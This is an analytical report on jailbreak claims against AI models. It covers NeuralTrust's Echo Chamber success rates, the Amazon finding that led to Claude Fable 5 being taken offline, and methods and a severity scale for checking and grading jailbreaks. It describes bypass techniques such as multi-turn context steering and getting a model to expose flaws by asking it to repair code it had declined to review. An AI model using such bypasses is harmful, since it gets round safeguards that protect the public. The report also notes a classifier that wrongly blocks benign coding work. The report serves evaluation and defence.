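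Businesses were deciding that week whether to adopt GPT-5, and a warning a year later would have been little use to them. Quick publication is therefore not in itself evidence of exaggeration, but a firm that wants to publish within a day has no time for hundreds of tests and human grading.

### NeuralTrust's Echo Chamber

Since June 2025, NeuralTrust had been promoting its technique, which steers a model gradually over a conversation. *Echo Chamber* (2025) reported success rates above 90% for sexism, violence, hate speech and pornography, about 80% for misinformation and self-harm, and above 40% for profanity and illegal activity. The post contains careless errors. It mentions 200 attempts per model, but the design it describes, with two starting prompts, eight categories and ten attempts for each combination, comes to 160. It also refers to tests on two models after naming five.

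Those slips hardly change the result, but NeuralTrust's press release claimed a success rate above 90% across categories "such as violence, hate speech, and illegal instructions". The blog post gave only "above 40%" for illegal activity, probably the category that would most worry a customer or government. In the trade press, SC Media's *AI jailbreak method tricks LLMs into poisoning their own context* raised the blog's figure slightly, from "approximately 80%" to "greater than 80%".

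The company's researchers later published much better evidence in *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (Alobaid, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2026). They ran an automated version of the attack on 12 tasks and seven models. It succeeded 45.0% of the time overall, compared with 28.6% for an earlier conversational attack and 9.5% for a well-known single prompt. On misinformation it succeeded 25% of the time, far below the 80% announced in June. The paper shows that the original rates were a poor guide to how the technique would perform elsewhere. It does not prove that they were false, because the models and tasks had changed and each of its category figures rests on only about 20 results.

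The paper also gives a good example of how much the procedure matters. When the researchers guided the conversations by hand, they could go back and reword a message that the model had refused, and they had up to four attempts at each task. They succeeded in 14 of 15 cases, or 93%. The automated tests used a different set of models, but a marketing department could truthfully advertise either 93% or 45%.

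NeuralTrust claimed that its six-step technique could succeed within one to three turns of conversation. *NeuralTrust's Echo Chamber*, an independent essay published on Substack in 2025, doubted this in one of its three objections. The objection is mostly unconvincing, because the first step is just choosing a goal and Alobaid and colleagues explain that several others can go into one message. Two or three turns are therefore plausible, though a single turn is harder to reconcile with the method.

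Another objection was that the information was trivial, because protesters knew how to make Molotov cocktails long before chatbots. The objection is right about the danger, but an easy question can still show that a model's refusals fail, even if it doesn't show that the failure helps an attacker. Souly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that anyone could answer online within an hour, so that publishing the answers would do no harm.

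The essay also complained, incorrectly, that NeuralTrust had averaged profanity with serious harms. The company reported results by category, but it did give profanity and violence equal weight when it advertised success above 90% in "half of the categories". Its writer, a self-described non-coder, relied heavily on the opinions of three chatbots. Their agreement is weak evidence, since users can easily lead a chatbot to endorse their suspicions. The essay's best points are credible because readers can check them against NeuralTrust's own posts.

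NeuralTrust did not replace the old figures after its paper appeared. Pignati (2025), in *Grok-4 Jailbreak*, gives success rates of 67%, 50% and 30% for three objectives, but not the number of attempts. The company updated this post in October 2026, nine months after the paper, but the post still advertises rates above 90% for violence and hate speech and omits the 45%. It also says that 73% of deployments have an exploitable vulnerability, citing NeuralTrust's own data in one place and a Gartner survey in another. It twice invites readers to try the company's gateway for free.

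The documented discrepancies and sales pitches don't establish whether anyone at NeuralTrust meant to mislead, and a small company can easily lose track of its own numbers. Still, most of the errors that matter make the threat look larger, as one would expect if nobody had much reason to correct them.

### Ranking one's customers

A firm that ranks models and also sells services to their makers has a different conflict of interest. It might flatter a customer to keep a contract, or give a poor rating to a lab that it hopes will buy help. Gray Swan has this conflict because its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes safety results for 78 models, including models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while the company also runs private tests for labs and accepts their sponsorship for its contests.

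There is no evidence that it has distorted the rankings, and Gray Swan takes some sensible precautions. It publishes an independence policy, hides the models' identities from contestants in its Arena, and keeps the benchmark questions private so that labs cannot train on them. However, keeping the questions private also prevents outsiders from repeating the test to look for favouritism.

Gray Swan also reports its contest results fairly modestly. In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. The company could have advertised the equally accurate but much more alarming figure that 26% of contestants broke a model.

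Non-profits can have this conflict too. FAR.AI also ranks models while charging some of their developers for its work. When it overstated its $58 attack on Grok 4.5, it had a new leaderboard to publicise, though no gateway to sell.

### Labs that count hours

Labs, in turn, tend to exaggerate the strength of their defences. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that testers had spent "thousands of hours" on Claude Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak.

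Suppose the total was 3,000 hours. If successes come at a steady average rate, we can be 95% confident that testers like these would need more than about 1,000 hours to find one. But if only 1% of the hours came from people skilled enough to succeed, the test amounts to 30 useful hours, and we can be equally confident only that a skilled attacker would need more than about ten. If a lab publishes the total without describing the testers, readers can't tell which interpretation is right. Ten hours is plausible for a strong team. According to Davies, UK AISI's testers needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and ten minutes to get other harmful content.

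Anthropic also played down the reported jailbreaks, describing them as harmless answers or minor findings that gave "no Mythos-specific uplift", meaning nothing that required the abilities of its most powerful models. This is a reasonable test of danger, but Anthropic applied it to its own product and didn't publish the reports. At the time, it was trying to get the model back online after one of those reports had led the US government to restrict it.

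Labs sometimes publish evidence against themselves. Zhu and colleagues reported that one attack got past Anthropic's deployed biology classifier 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, in a test with 25 harmful prompts. The test was on earlier models, so it does not contradict the statement about Fable 5. The result is far more informative than a count of hours because it includes a method, a target and a success rate.

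### Pliny and Fable 5

The June 2026 dispute over Pliny the Liberator's claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 was partly about what counts as a jailbreak. Pliny claimed to have obtained harmful material on hacking and chemistry by using several AI agents together, and published what were supposedly the model's hidden instructions. Anthropic replied that the examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Anthropic did not confirm that the instructions were authentic.

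Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* attributes such disputes to different definitions of "jailbreak". Labs often reserve the word for a complete and reliable bypass, while finders apply it to any answer the lab meant to prevent. Under those definitions, Pliny and Anthropic could both be right. Anthropic acknowledged that narrow jailbreaks get past every safeguard in the industry, so it would not be surprising if Pliny had found one. Pliny may also have obtained answers that only looked dangerous. Neither side published enough for outsiders to tell which happened, and nobody had independently verified either account when the article was written.

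Some coverage dropped the uncertainty. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) described Fable 5 as having guardrails against creating cyberattacks, then continued, "Well, that restriction was bypassed within days." Bruce Schneier is a respected security expert with no obvious interest in promoting Pliny, so many readers would take the sentence as confirmation. Pliny gained attention from the claim and Anthropic had a product to protect, but we can't tell from these incentives who was right.

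### Danger as advertising

A lab can also attract customers by announcing that its model is dangerous. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it warned that the model had found tens of thousands of bugs across nearly every operating system, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). The company withheld the model from general release but let selected organisations use it to find and fix flaws. Major companies and governments were soon pressing for access.

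Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and is now the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, objected that Anthropic had not compared Mythos with existing security tools or published its false-positive rate. In comments reproduced by the AI Now Institute, she argued that the restricted release served the company's "safety first" image while preventing experts from checking its claims. In the formula, keeping the model private lowers q. Ajder, another commentator in the same article, thought the claims were substantial and that this was not "security theatre".

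Khlaaf was right about the missing comparisons. A count of bugs means little without the number of false alarms and some idea of what cheaper tools would have found. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reports that Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security and trust officer, said Mythos helped experienced staff reduce false positives, but it gives no false-positive rate. Another Anthropic tool, OSS Scanner, later overrated most of the flaws it reported to curl.

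Some outside testing took place despite the restricted release. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos and found "a step up over previous frontier models" (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). The improvement was greatest in simulated attacks with many steps. Quinn reported that the institute could not determine at the time whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

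The most thorough public review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), included the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI concluded that the improvement in writing working exploits was real and large, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was much less sure about the improvement in finding flaws, because organisations using Mythos had reported many more flaws but had also spent much more on looking for them. A similar increase in spending on an older model might have found a good share of the same bugs.

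That supports Anthropic's claim about exploits but leaves open Khlaaf's main question about bug-finding. Commentators without a model to sell also found Anthropic's claims hard to judge. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers should treat model announcements as advertising aimed at customers and investors, and criticises the podcaster Rob Wiblin for repeating Anthropic's claims with little analysis. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin put the chance that they were overstated at 50/50.

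Outsiders can only infer Anthropic's motives. It benefited from the publicity, but it also gave up sales by restricting the model and, according to Epoch AI, launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software. A company that thought the danger was imaginary could have advertised more cheaply, so the spending makes it more likely that Anthropic believed its warning. But a sincere company can still choose the most impressive numbers and leave out the false alarms.

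## How did one jailbreak report take Claude Fable 5 offline?

On 9 June 2026, two months after withholding Claude Mythos Preview from general release, Anthropic began selling a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. It launched Claude Mythos 5 alongside it, but only for a small group of trusted partners. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Three days later, the US government restricted access to both, and Anthropic took them offline worldwide. A report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, prompted the restrictions. The researchers had found a narrow way past Fable 5's safeguards. Pliny the Liberator's claim about the model that month was separate from this report.

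### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 soon after its launch, and the company promptly told Anthropic what they had found, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other labs.

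At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* went further, reporting that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Axios had reported only that the other companies called, and nothing published about Amazon's report supports the claim about full abilities.

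On Friday the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not do so, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposing export controls. Anthropic now needed a licence to supply the models to any other country or any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and the models were offline by about 10 p.m.

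Lutnick seems to have intended a complete shutdown, although the letter did not order one. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

### What the researchers did

*The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by the bug bounty pioneer Katie Moussouris of her company Luta Security, gives the most detailed public account of Amazon's report. The researchers collected open-source code with publicly recorded flaws and wrote new code with planted flaws. They gave this code to Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, another Claude model. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested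 the repairs.

Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that the technique could also help an attacker, because the model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Someone who wanted to break into a program could ask the model to repair it and learn its weaknesses from the fixes.

Anthropic's account of the report changed slightly over time. On the night of the shutdown, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described a demonstration that identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", but did not mention code for exploiting them. On 30 June Anthropic disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. That code may be one of the test scripts that Moussouris describes, since a script that checks a repair often tries to trigger the flaw. Even so, it was the part of the report most likely to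 worry an official.

### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and seven others that it names. If so, the technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models, at least for the flaws in Amazon's report.

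Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but some of its critics' colleagues reached a similar view. *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, cites several officials who said Amazon's document was misleading because GPT-5.5 had the same worrying abilities. The officials were anonymous but had no evident reason to help Anthropic.

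However, the comparison used flaws that every model could find, so it cannot show whether the technique would also get Fable 5 to reveal a flaw that only a Mythos-class model could find. Models may have seen the publicly recorded flaws during training, and the planted ones may have been simple too. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". That fits the examples in the report, but Anthropic gave no results for harder code, where such capabilities would show.

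### The reviewer Anthropic chose

Anthropic privately sent Moussouris the report and asked for her opinion, apparently before anyone there expected export controls. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling software flaws, and she sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls.

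Moussouris concluded that Amazon had not bypassed anything. Defenders need a model that can find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, and she argued that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. She had a long-standing position on the wider issue, having spent years negotiating exemptions for defensive work from international export controls on hacking tools. Her description of what the researchers did is therefore more useful than her verdict, and it is specific enough for Amazon or the government to correct if it is wrong.

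About 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls. Moussouris noted that her colleagues had not read the report, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had. The signatories could judge from experience what other models can do, but they could not confirm her review of what Amazon found. However, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar told Sy and Hudgins, of PBS, that many experts "who have seen the report" thought other models could do similar things.

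The letter was also awkward for Anthropic, which maintains that Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. According to Kahn, the letter stated that Mythos-class models were good at both but "not uniquely good at these tasks".

The choice of reviewer made matters worse with the administration. Officials regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), and disliked seeing Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity chief whom President Trump had fired, praise her. Their objections have no bearing on whether her analysis was right, but a review is unlikely to settle a dispute when one side has picked the reviewer and the other distrusts her.

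### Was it a jailbreak?

Fable 5 refused one request, then gave much of the same information in response to another. That fits the usual meaning of a narrow jailbreak, and Anthropic calls the technique a "bypass", which it treats as a synonym for "jailbreak". Moussouris disagrees because, in her view, the model was doing something legitimate and its mistake was the first refusal.

Anthropic's later guidance on its classifiers partly supports her. It lists fixing simple or already identified flaws as a benign use that the classifiers are not meant to block. But it lists developing exploits among the riskier activities that Anthropic expects to block, and the one exploit demonstration may fall into that category.

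David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, took the opposite position from Moussouris, arguing that a way past the guardrails on a cyberweapon would almost have to be serious, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks and Moussouris disagree mainly about how much danger the researchers' work revealed, and calling it a jailbreak does not settle that question.

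### Who asked, who knew and who refused

It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to look at Fable 5. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Jassy raised the finding himself during an unrelated call. But *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report in which an unnamed source says the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks", which fits either account. Both could be true if officials made a general request and Jassy later chose when to answer it.

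If Amazon was answering a question from the government, its conduct was routine. Volunteering the warning would be more unusual, because a company would normally give a partner time to respond before reporting a problem with its product. Anthropic had at most two days between the launch and Jassy's call. Google's Project Zero allows vendors seven days even when attackers are already using a flaw, but that deadline is for publication, and Amazon told officials rather than the public.

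The two sides also disagree about the launch. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved it. An administration official told Axios that Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. The Commerce Department's tests before the launch had found no significant concerns, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. But the executive order of 2 June had created only a voluntary review, with no official role for the government in approving releases, so "approval" may have meant little more than that nobody objected.

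Accounts of Friday's conversations are harder to reconcile. One official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side says the warning came at about 1 p.m., with a 90-minute deadline and no explanation of the threat. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused". A person briefed on the calls replied that Anthropic had been happy to discuss the concerns. Both statements could be accurate, since Anthropic could have been willing to discuss the jailbreak without agreeing to fix it or withdraw the model.

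Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence, but it already had a copy of the report it believed was behind the directive, and Amazon had told it about the finding. Anthropic probably understood the technique quite well, but may not have known until Friday that officials considered it a national security threat.

Officials may also have had a reason they did not give Anthropic. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person who said the government acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. It is still unclear what evidence the government had.

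The suspicion stemmed partly from an episode some weeks earlier, when the administration objected to a foreign telecommunications company with suspected Chinese ties having access to Mythos, and Anthropic cut the company off. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan summarise. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* draws on the same reporting. Amazon's report may therefore have affected when the government acted more than whether it acted.

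### What each party stood to lose

Amazon's most obvious financial interest was in keeping Fable 5 available. It has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and plans to add as much as $20 billion, according to GeekWire. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon recorded $53.4 billion of non-operating income in the second quarter of 2026, mainly from its Anthropic investments. That was nearly twice its operating income. Amazon also sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service and supplies chips for training and running them, so the shutdown threatened its sales as well as its investment.

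Amazon also had reasons to worry about a real flaw. It runs computer systems for many businesses and public bodies, which would be likely targets if hackers gained a powerful new tool. It was also one of the first companies to use Mythos to search its own software for flaws. There is no public evidence that Amazon had a commercial motive for the warning, such as winning officials' trust, though it is possible. It is also unclear whether Jassy expected the government to respond with export controls.

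Anthropic had the most to lose. Investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, and it had filed to sell shares to the public, so it would have had a strong incentive to call even a serious jailbreak minor. It also decided for itself how serious Amazon's finding was, ran the comparison with other models and chose the outside reviewer. Its conclusion could still be right, and because it named the models it tested, rivals and researchers could challenge its claim.

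The officials made their demand to Anthropic less than a day after Amazon's warning, and their incentives favoured caution. The public would blame them if they left Fable 5 online and someone used it in a major attack, but an unnecessary suspension would mostly hurt Anthropic and its customers.

Months of conflict had also left officials with little trust in Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. Sacks denied that this dispute had influenced the export controls. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made that denial less convincing the next day when he boasted that events had proved the Pentagon right to drop Anthropic.

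### Getting the models back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had ended without agreement. According to a US official quoted by Axios, Anthropic wanted to show that it had already dealt with the problem. The NSA and CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, told Anthropic that its changes were not good enough, and the company made more. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

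The main technical change was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, while CyberScoop reports 99.9%. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 found for Amazon, so the classifier adds little protection against those flaws. The classifier would matter much more if the technique could also have revealed flaws that Opus 4.8 cannot find.

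The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Before the shutdown, the safeguards had activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Anthropic did not say how much the new classifier added to that rate. Even a small increase could affect many people, because ordinary requests far outnumber attacks. Suppose developers send a million coding requests a day, and 1,000 of them use Amazon's technique for an attack. A classifier that stops 99% of the attacks will block 990. If it also wrongly blocks 1% of the other requests, it will stop about 10,000 harmless ones, or ten for each attack blocked. With a 0.1% error rate, the ratio would be about one to one. The block rate alone is therefore not enough to judge whether the change was worthwhile.

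Moussouris had predicted that a fix would get in defenders' way, and she was right. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she called the new safeguards "friendly fire" and argued that they would hurt smaller organisations most, since few of those would ever qualify for Mythos. Her earlier claim that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour was too strong if the 99% figure is right.

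CAISI's opinion is known mainly secondhand. Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is hard to reconcile with the official's account, in which CAISI rejected Anthropic's first changes. CAISI may have thought the safeguards were strong in general but wanted this particular gap closed. Publishing its results might have settled the matter, but days after the 2 June executive order, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

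### Did Anthropic's warnings raise the stakes?

Sacks used Anthropic's earlier warnings about Mythos against the company. He claimed that Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon and was now putting its consumer product ahead of safety. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* reports a similar view among observers, who thought a company that advertised danger should not be surprised when the government believed it.

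The warnings almost certainly made a minor jailbreak look worse. If the underlying model was as dangerous as Anthropic said, the case for selling Fable 5 depended entirely on its safeguards, and any way past them called that case into question. This explains why the comparison with GPT-5.5 persuaded so few officials. One told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Officials were worried that the technique might produce more than the results Anthropic was arguing about.

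This does not mean Anthropic should have kept quiet. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute and a review by Epoch AI both supported the company's claim that Mythos was a real advance in hacking ability, and the US government would probably have learned this from its own testing. If a lab's warnings make it more likely to lose a product, other labs have a reason to warn less. Nolan reported that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, feared the directive would discourage labs from being open with the government.

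### What a severity scale and an outside checker could have changed

When there is no agreed way to judge severity, a finding may get attention because of who reports it. Rich Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI and got only an automatic reply. When the head of Amazon described a much narrower technique, he reached the Treasury secretary the same day.

With an agreed scale, Anthropic and the government would at least have been answering the same question. On the draft scale that Anthropic published afterwards, a jailbreak with no capability gain gets the lowest grade, which Amazon's examples would probably have received if Anthropic's comparison is right. But officials could have replied that nobody would know the capability gain until someone tried the technique on harder code. They would still have needed a test by someone both sides trusted.

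Such a test might not have prevented a short suspension. Let p be the chance that a jailbreak unlocks a model's full hacking abilities, D the damage this would cause each day, and S the daily cost of suspending the model. On average, suspension is worthwhile when

p × D > S.

In a hypothetical example, D is $1 billion and S is $50 million, so officials should suspend the model if p is above 5%. After an alarming call from the head of a large technology company, they might reasonably put p at 10%. If an outside checker then finds in two days that the technique gives attackers nothing new, p might fall to 1%, and officials should restore the model. The suspension would have cost $100 million. At the same daily cost, the 18 full days Fable 5 was actually offline would have cost $900 million.

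The government had people who could run the test. CEPA, a think tank, notes that both the United States and the United Kingdom had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, and CAISI belongs to the same department that imposed the controls. According to Axios, the government tested the jailbreak itself once the issue seemed to need attention, but the account does not give the results or make clear whether they came before Lutnick's letter. There was no agreement to wait for a checker's answer, and the checker did not have permission to publish it.

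Even a trusted public finding would have addressed only the jailbreak. If officials were also acting on a suspicion about Chinese access to Mythos, proof that Amazon's technique was harmless would not have reassured them.

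## How can a jailbreak claim be checked and graded?

When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, it had no agreement with Anthropic on how to test the reported jailbreak or describe its severity. Nobody can grade a jailbreak without first testing whether it works as its finder claims and what it gives an attacker. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It based the idea on CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, which has a long and mixed record.

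### Testing the technique

The checker first records the model version, its hidden instructions, the randomness setting, the time allowed for reasoning and the tools available, then keeps them all the same. Otherwise, a test might fail only because the lab has updated the model since the finder succeeded. Fixed settings also make it fair to compare models, which is why FAR.AI tested all four under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. This is easy with an open-weight model, since anyone can keep a copy. With a closed model, outsiders depend on the lab to keep the old version and its classifiers running.

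The checker then tries the technique on questions the finder has not seen. A finder who tries many wordings and reports the best one will overestimate how well it works, even without meaning to. Suppose a finder writes 50 wordings, each with a true success rate of 20%, and tries them all on the same ten questions. If the results are independent, there is about an 81% chance that at least one wording succeeds on five or more. The finder can truthfully report a 50% success rate, but that wording will probably succeed on only about 20% of new questions.

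New questions are expensive to write because they have to be as hard as the old ones, and only a specialist can write good questions about weapons. New questions also stop being useful once a lab can train on them.

Counting every attempt, including those that a filter blocked or the tester abandoned, prevents a lucky success from looking like a reliable technique. Gray Swan's tracker reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model. In November 2026 this was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 50 tries would have about a 51% chance of breaking the first model and a 95% chance of breaking the second. Software can log attempts with little effort, but a person who rewords prompts by hand has to record each failure. More precise estimates also cost more because they require more attempts.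 Measuring a success rate near 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 100 attempts, and to within five takes about 400.

The count should include a run without the jailbreak, since models answer some supposedly forbidden questions without one. MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, first scores each system on plain questions, then turns each question into several attacks and scores the system again. The gap between the scores shows how much the attacks added. MLCommons also gives its automated grader the original question along with the answer, which helps determine whether the attacker got what they wanted.

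### Grading the answers blind

Automated graders can't reliably tell whether a set of instructions would work, so domain experts should grade at least a sample. The experts should not know which answers came from the jailbroken model, because if they expect a dangerous answer, they may give too much credit to one that is fluent but useless. The checker can hide the source by mixing in answers from weaker models, passages from public sources and answers with deliberate mistakes.

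Two experts should grade each answer separately, and the checker should report how far they agree. Simple percentages can mislead when most answers are harmless. Suppose each expert marks 10% of the answers as dangerous and they agree on 90% of them. Two people who marked 10% at random would agree 82% of the time. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

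Corrected for chance, the experts' agreement is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. They agree much less than a reader might assume from the 90% figure, and the checker should find out why before relying on their grades.

Expert grading is usually the most expensive part of the check. If two experts each spend 15 minutes per answer on 200 answers and charge $150 an hour, the grading costs $15,000. Few people can judge an answer about biological weapons, and some of them already work for the labs.

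### Comparing with what attackers already have

The checker also puts the same questions to weaker models and ordinary tools, such as search engines and vulnerability scanners. Without this comparison, the checker may mistake information that anyone could get for a new danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a similar method, the relative capability assessment, which compares a new model with models that testers have already evaluated.

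The difficulty of the test tasks can decide how much a jailbreak seems to add. Suppose a jailbroken model solves 95 of 100 easy hacking tasks and 40 of 100 hard ones, while the best freely available alternative solves 93 and 5. The jailbreak seems to add almost nothing on the easy tasks, but it lets an attacker solve 35 more of the hard ones. Anthropic's comparison for Fable 5 could not have shown such a gap, because it used only flaws that every model could find.

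The checker has to give the weaker models as many attempts and as much skilled prompting as the jailbroken one, or the gain will look too large. This can double the cost of the test. A checker can save time and money by first trying the technique on a few new questions and calling in the experts only if it works. Stopping early because the weaker models do just as well is riskier, unless the tasks include some that those models should fail.

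### Keeping the evidence contained

Testing a biological jailbreak can produce the material that the safeguards are meant to block. The checker can split up the prompt and the answers so that few people hold both. The person running the jailbreak needs the prompt but does not have to be able to judge the answers. Experts can judge them without seeing the prompt, working on an offline computer at the lab or a government office and taking away only their scores. The lab needs the prompt to fix the weakness.

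The checker could also give each expert only part of a long answer. This is safer, but an expert who sees one stage of a procedure may not notice that it doesn't follow from the stage before. Harmless mathematics questions, like those Nikolić and colleagues used to measure the jailbreak tax, can test whether a technique damages a model's reasoning. They can't test whether the model knows how to make a weapon, so a checker who uses them needs fewer dangerous answers but still needs some.

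Member companies of the Frontier Model Forum can privately warn one another about flaws, including jailbreaks, under a March 2025 agreement described in the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a congressional hearing that the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Barton-Cooper's tests and FAR.AI's found that some models from SpaceXAI and DeepSeek were easy to jailbreak, but neither company is on that list.

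*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposes a coordination centre that would route reports in a standard format to everyone affected. The centre could send a jailbreak prompt only to labs whose models it works on, and a summary to everyone else. It would hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, so it would need very good security.

A public summary can be useful without the prompt or the answers. It would give the model version, the dates, the numbers of questions and attempts, the success rates with and without the jailbreak, how far the experts agreed, and the alternatives tested. Readers would still have to trust the checker, but rivals could question the method, and another checker with access could repeat the check.

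### Anthropic's severity scale

Labs need to rank jailbreaks because they can't expect to eliminate them. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The article also names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies working with Anthropic on a scale for ranking jailbreaks.

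Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale after it restored the model. A rater scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 0 if it adds nothing | 4 if it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
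| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | 0 if it works on only one vulnerability | Works on many different targets or tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and prompting skill it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works with a single prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Full score if it is public or very easy to find |

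A jailbreak scores higher for capability gain if it helps expert hackers as well as novices. Its score for ease of weaponization depends instead on how much skill with language models it takes to use. A jailbreak that needs an expert prompter but produces attacks no human could easily write would score high for capability gain and low for ease. Anthropic also lowers the capability gain score if many of the outputs are wrong and only an expert could pick out the good ones.

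The rater adds the four scores, and a table converts the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant five, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one, and a lab that fixed ten low jailbreaks but left a critical one open would have removed only a small part of the danger.

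If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is graded CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. This keeps a harmless technique from getting a high grade just because everyone can use it.

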